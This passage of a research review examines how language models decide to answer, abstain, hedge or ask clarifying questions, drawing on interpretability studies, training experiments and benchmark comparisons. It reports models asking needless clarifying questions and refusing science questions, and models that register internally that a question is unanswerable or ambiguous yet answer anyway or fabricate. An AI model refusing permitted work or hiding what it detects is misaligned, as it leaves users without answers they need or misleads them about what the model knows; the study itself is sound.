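If a component is irrelevant, its gate opens or closes as the pressure pushes it. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. These two groups form the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

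The components that promote commitment tend to come earlier in the network. Even when the model eventually abstains, contributions to the margin favour answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, and then their total drops sharply. When the model answers an unanswerable question, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then drops too little to make the margin negative.

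The names of the two groups don't fully describe what their components do. The gating method sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, which need not match the direction in which they push overall. When the researchers deleted the commitment-promoting components, switches from abstaining to answering were more common than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), although the group's name suggests the opposite. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently help to distinguish answerable questions as well as push towards an answer.

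Amplifying the components had the expected effects. The table gives averages on test questions when the researchers multiplied one group's output by up to three.

| Change to the model | Leans towards answering unanswerable questions | Leans towards abstaining on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

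In the first row, the unmodified models wrongly leaned towards abstaining about as often as they wrongly leaned towards answering. This complicates the idea that abstention comes too late and too weakly. A stronger correction works like a flat bonus for "I don't know", so it makes models wrongly lean towards answering less often but wrongly lean towards abstaining more often.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read each circuit component's contribution and decide whether to abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only about 69%. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that the model loses when it adds the contributions together. However, the small network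 learned from labelled examples, so ordinary reward training might not find the same solution.

### Familiar names and a default "can't answer" signal

Other researchers have found a mechanism by which a model declines to answer by default. *Circuit Tracing* describes Anthropic's method, which replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. Researchers can then trace which features contributed to a particular output. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

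In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name and apologised that it could not find a record of him. Features associated with being unable to answer contributed to this reply, and the researchers concluded that these features are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", because features for known people and known answers suppressed the default features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

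The same mechanism can explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model abstained. The familiar name had apparently turned off the default even though the model lacked the fact it needed.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models. The features worked across basketball players, films, cities and songs. One was active for the real film "12 Angry Men" and another for the invented "20 Angry Men".

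The researchers then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing the feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced how often the model declined only slightly, but could make it invent facts about a non-existent player. The unknown-name feature also reduced later components' attention to the name. Those components normally retrieve facts about the name, so the feature interferes with recall as well as making the model more likely to decline.

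Both studies needed strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added a signal about twice as large as the model's total activation at that point, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Activating the unknown-name features alone did not make Claude abstain on the Jordan question. The features can influence abstention, but other parts of the models must contribute too.

### A default to abstain and a build-up towards answering

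Anthropic's account starts with a default towards abstaining, whereas the Commit-Abstain Circuit starts with a push towards answering, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic followed particular features, while Nguyen and colleagues added up contributions to the margin. A default abstention signal can be active even when the total favours an answer. In the Batkin example, sports features pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but the default push towards an apology was stronger.

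The questions also differ. A question about an invented athlete contains an unfamiliar name, but one about an unsolved problem or an incomplete set of documents may contain only familiar names. If the ten open models have a default like Claude's, familiar names might switch it off early, so the models would need a later correction. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies applied both methods to the same model and questions. The models themselves may also differ, because their developers trained them on different examples and rewards.

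The payphone and Karpathy examples suggest two tasks for training. Qwen3 often identified that the rate was missing but ignored this in its reply, so training needed to make its replies better reflect what it had detected. Claude treated a question as answerable because it recognized a name, so its internal signal of whether it could answer needed to be more accurate. A penalty for wrong answers could encourage either improvement, but it could also make the model abstain more often on all questions, as in the runs that collapsed.

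### Which training stage is responsible

Ferrando and colleagues found their name features in Gemma's base model, using a tool trained on ordinary text, and the same features controlled whether the chat model abstained. They infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Consistent with this, Claude continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", and apologised only when the question came in the assistant format. Models therefore seem to learn to recognise names largely in pretraining, and to abstain on unfamiliar ones in later training.

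Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat models more directly. They calculated one direction separating true from false statements and another separating harmful from harmless requests, then tested whether the base model's directions worked in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test in the chat model | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
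|---|---|---|
| Classifies statements about cities as true or false | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Flips true/false replies about cities (1 = completely) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 100% | 8% |

Later training left the truth signal almost unchanged but substantially altered the refusal signal. Refusal of harmful requests appears to use a different mechanism from abstention. Du and Hu found the two nearly unrelated inside their models, as did Li and Gu.

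The truth signal is only indirect evidence about abstention, because judging whether a statement is true is different from detecting that one has no answer. Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons to try to explain why chat models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. They were much the same before and after training, so something else must cause the difference.

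None of this evidence separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reward training. Du and colleagues included models trained with only supervised fine-tuning, but other developers had made them from the same base models with different data, so any difference between such a model and the finished chat model could come from the data, the reward or both. A clearer test would be to measure the same signals at successive checkpoints of one model, trained with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

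### Origin and intent

A circuit describes how a finished model produces a reply, and several training histories could lead to the same circuit. A weak late correction might come from too few examples of "I don't know", from a reward that gave no credit for abstaining, or from pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results cannot distinguish these causes.

Even the location of a mechanism can be uncertain. *H-Neurons* (2025) aimed to trace neurons associated with hallucination back to pretraining and measure how later training changed them. A retest, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict errors and that suppressing them as a group affects accuracy. But the selected neurons represented larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Tracing a few of them through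 training could therefore miss much of the mechanism.

The unknown-name feature would look the same whether Google intended the model to abstain or the behaviour arose by accident, so evidence of intent has to come from outside the model. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourages abstention to reduce hallucinations, so Google wanted that behaviour in some form. We also can't tell from the feature whether Google wanted the model to abstain as often as it did.

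To find the origin, researchers have to change the training, as the error-penalty experiments did by changing the rewards. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* does this for supervised fine-tuning. It traces abstention to individual training examples and compares the effects of deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses.

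## Observations of released models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial assistant with a different reward, but they can measure how often it asks clarifying questions, abstains or hedges. They can then compare those rates across prompts, with rival models or with the model's predecessor. Changing the prompt shows what a model can already do. Comparing a model with its predecessor gives more evidence about training, although many things usually change between versions.

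### Clarifying questions

Recent models still tend to answer an ambiguous request first and leave the user to correct them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models in November. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, revealed details only when the model asked about them, and corrected any wrong assumption. When given no instructions about ambiguity, all four usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

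The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 two other sets of instructions. One told it to ask a clarifying question whenever it detected ambiguity. They wrote the other after reviewing failed conversations of both kinds. These are the averages per conversation on AmbigQA.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
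| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Guidance based on past failures | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

The simple instruction removed about 0.5 wrong assumptions per conversation and added about 2.5 needless questions. That is worthwhile only if a user minds a wrong assumption at least about five times as much as a needless question. On a chart-drawing task, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%, so whether it makes a model ask too much also depends on the task.

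The model's parameters were the same in every row, so GPT-5.4 could ask clarifying questions but by default did not, as Herlihy and colleagues had found with GPT-4. The experiment cannot explain this default, which could come from imitation, preference training or both. It also counts a list of answers for several meanings as a series of separate assumptions, so a response that hedged this way could not score well.

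Models asked more questions in a July test of 16 model set-ups, reported in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Most averaged between one and two turns of questions before answering, perhaps partly because the researchers kept only requests that were visibly ambiguous from their wording and had no dominant meaning. A model earned 1 point for identifying the intended meaning and lost points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions.

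| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | Almost none | 0.27 |

Llama 4 Scout asked questions for almost one more turn than GPT-4.1 and did about equally well at finding the intended meaning. K2-Think V2 lost most of its points for length. A model's rank therefore depends on how heavily the researchers penalize length.

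Step-by-step reasoning alone does not seem to make models ask more. Three of the models ran both with and without it, which comes closer to changing one thing at a time. With reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent more turns asking (1.07, up from 0.96), while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast spent fewer (1.06, down from 1.16, and 1.15, down from 1.39).

The user's behaviour made a larger difference. Qwen 3.5 Flash spent 1.98 turns asking questions when the simulated user gave vague replies, and 2.33 when the user contradicted earlier statements. It still found the right meaning less often than with a cooperative user. A company whose customers write unclear replies would therefore record more questions from the same model.

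### Noticing ambiguity without asking

A model might fail to ask a clarifying question because it doesn't detect the ambiguity. In May 2026, Su and Cardie tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* by having ten models answer 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and separately judge whether each question was ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, were already old by then.

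Most of the models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but gave an answer more than 95% of the time when asked to answer the same questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages raised accuracy and made the models ask for clarification even less often.

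The gap is real, but saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous overstates their ability. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and without the passages some labelled fewer than 40% of the clear questions correctly. For example, a model that labelled 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones as ambiguous would catch most of the ambiguity, yet its labels would be barely informative. If it asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would ask many needless questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling about 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of ambiguous ones.

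The prompt told the models to answer directly, which could also explain the lack of questions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that annotators find helpful and so teaches models to hide their awareness of ambiguity. The results are compatible with this but don't confirm it, because all ten models were finished products and none had a version trained with a different reward for comparison.

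### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The sessions involve real users, whereas benchmarks use invented ones. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

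Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping into groups, of which these were the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

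Only the third group consists of clarifying questions in the narrow sense. Offering a choice and seeking approval are closer to deferral, because they leave a decision to the user. Missing credentials block the model however confident it is. A single figure for how often the model asks therefore combines behaviours that could have different causes.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which is the clearest evidence of intent from any product. It does not say how it does this, or how often Claude asked before that training. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts, may affect the number of questions counted. Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, as the value-of-information rule would predict. But harder tasks also have more steps at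 which to stop, and experienced users may bring more hard tasks.

### Abstention when errors cost points

The most useful late-2026 figures on abstention come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test that explicitly penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it because most benchmarks reward guessing. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

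On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

The better policy depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly. At a hallucination rate of 4%, it would have answered 4% of the remaining 40% wrongly, or 1.6% of all questions. With λ = 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon about 58. With λ = 3, Fable 5.2 drops to 43 and Carbon only to about 55. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice for someone who can check the answers; otherwise Carbon is better.

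A model can have a low hallucination rate without being capable. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, had the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. A small model can reach a low rate by declining almost every question, but its net score will then be close to zero.

### Successive models from one developer

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes some differences between companies, such as house style and raters. The table uses the hallucination rate throughout. The OpenAI rates are converted from the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues published.

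| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | 88% → 4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 36% → 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% → 73% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 99% → 33% |

Google's models changed the most. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time, 53%, but the same hallucination rate as the two Gemini 2.5 models. It knew more facts but was no more likely to abstain when it didn't know the answer. The tendency to guess rather than abstain changed with Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's progress to fewer hallucinations. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on this test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini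 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Fable 5.2 later overtook it.

Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, so scores from the two versions are hard to compare exactly. But this change is unlikely to explain an 84-point fall in the rate, because the rate excludes questions a model gets right.

Anthropic's models moved in the other direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when unsure than Opus 4.8 did, although its net score rose by 7 points. In figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 gave about 65 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, and Fable 5.1 gave about 67 and 24. At λ = 1, both models score 43, because the two extra right answers offset the two extra wrong ones. At λ = 3, they would score about −1 and −4, and the older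 model would lead.

Within about a year, one company's models began to abstain far more and another's to abstain less, while both became more capable. Greater scale or more training with rewards therefore does not shift every model's behaviour in the same direction.

The OpenAI pair also suggests which questions a model abstains on. When o4-mini answered, it was right 24% of the time. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew the same facts and had abstained at random on 52% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right. It got 22%, so unless it knew much more than o4-mini, it must have abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* gives an anecdote about top-range models. A Stanford mathematician tried the same unsolved problem on OpenAI's models for a year. The earlier ones gave wrong answers, and the latest responded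 that it could not solve the problem.

### Does reasoning make models abstain?

When OpenAI launched SimpleQA, its early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the o1 models used their extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, suggests the opposite. It ran 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and worsened it even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers most.

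The two findings involve different kinds of questions. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model only has to recognize when it lacks that answer. Many AbstentionBench questions have no definite answer, and ordinary RLVR doesn't train models on such questions. The AbstentionBench result therefore fits the training experiments of Shi and colleagues. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain, much as Li and Gu found in Qwen3.

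AbstentionBench also defines abstention broadly, as refusing to answer *definitively*. Some replies that it counts as abstentions would be hedges under the narrower definition.

### What else changes between two models

A new model rarely differs from the old one only in its reward. It may be larger, and a larger model knows more, so the questions it still misses are harder. The company may also have changed the fine-tuning examples, the raters' comparisons or the reward, and companies seldom publish what they changed. Google's fall from 88% to 4% could come from an error penalty, from many examples of "I don't know", or from a confidence threshold applied after training. The controlled experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that changing the reward alone could produce a very large shift, but the other changes could also produce one.

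Safety policies can also be mistaken for changes in what a model knows. Anthropic's Fable models decline some questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and an optional fallback passes these to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, the fallback sent about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly scientific ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly reflects that model's answers.

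*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score to 56%. A researcher who recorded them as "no answer" might conclude that the model was unsure of the chemistry, when a rule had stopped it from answering.

A company can use the system prompt in its own app to tell the model to add caveats, ask questions or be brief. Tests that access the model directly don't include this prompt, so their results may differ from what the app's users see. The company can also change the prompt at any time without retraining the model.

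### The decline of medical disclaimers

The best count of deferral covers models from several companies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, and 1,500 medical images to models that can read images. They then searched the replies for medical disclaimers.

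| Type of reply | Earliest year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Interpretations of medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

Developers used human preferences as a reward throughout this period, so such training does not by itself keep disclaimers common. Raters may have come to prefer replies without them, or companies may have asked for fewer. The models also became more accurate, which would justify some of the decline but hardly a fall to 1% on X-rays and mammograms. Counting disclaimers does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

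The fall also fits poorly with OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which still called for a brief disclaimer on medical topics. But the yearly figures combine several companies, so they don't measure how well OpenAI's models followed it. A disclaimer is also only one form of deferral. A reply can tell someone to see a cardiologist today without stating that the writer is not a doctor, and that advice may be more useful than the disclaimer.

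### Firmer prompts and fewer hedges

*Demands Are All You Need*, a small experiment from February 2026, found that the wording of a request changed how much three inexpensive models hedged. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 50 questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 of fact, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. They answered each question under three wordings, which gave 900 responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

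| Wording added to the question | Opinion | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation to share caveats and nuances | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| None | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| A demand for a straight answer without qualifiers | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The paper describes this as an effect of how commanding a prompt is. But the first wording asks for caveats and the last forbids them, so the experiment mostly measures whether the models follow instructions. A fairer test would vary the prompt's tone without mentioning caveats.

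The middle row is more informative. With nothing added to the prompt, the models barely hedged on easy facts, unlike InstructGPT in the cannonball example. Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged most overall, but nearly all of its lead came from the wording that invited caveats. Without added wording, it scored 0.89, and each of the others scored 0.80. The paper suggests that RLHF may have taught the models to hedge on matters of opinion, but a test of finished models cannot confirm this.

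Each model answered each question only once under each wording. A person rescored 100 of the responses and matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 67 and within one point on 92. The experiment did not measure whether the firmer answers were right, and the factual questions were too easy for doubt to be useful. One reply shows that an instruction can move a hedge instead of removing it. When asked for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, Claude said no, then added that it had left out the qualifiers only because the user wanted none, and that the result was misleading.

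### Skipping puzzles when guessing is free

In another informal experiment, chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek received 20 very hard maths puzzles. They could use up to ten "lifelines" to skip puzzles. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a skip earned nothing. Skipping could therefore never raise the score, yet the models typically skipped two or three puzzles. A base version of Llama skipped none. The experimenter concluded that RLHF had trained the models to avoid failure even if that lowered their score.

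Skipping would be a habit that outlasts its incentive if the models had once earned reward for it and kept doing it after the reward was gone. The experiment doesn't establish that they ever earned reward for it, because nobody outside the companies knows how training scored a skipped question. A simpler possible explanation is that offering ten lifelines in the prompt implies that some should be used, and the number of skips did change with the number offered. Base models are a poor comparison, since they may ignore the rules altogether. Another exception was "Monday", a sarcastic ChatGPT persona, which also skipped nothing. If it was an ordinary ChatGPT model with different instructions, changing the prompt was enough to remove the behaviour.

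The mistake also lost few points. If a model had a 5% chance of solving each of three puzzles, skipping them lost it 0.15 points on average. The experimenter reports more than 40 runs but gives no table of results, and does not say whether the models skipped the puzzles on which they reported the least confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues warned released models of heavy penalties, but the models still hardly ever abstained. Announcing points in a prompt evidently does little to affect what these models do. The loss of abstention that Shi and colleagues measured is still better evidence that a habit can outlast its incentive, because they controlled the training.
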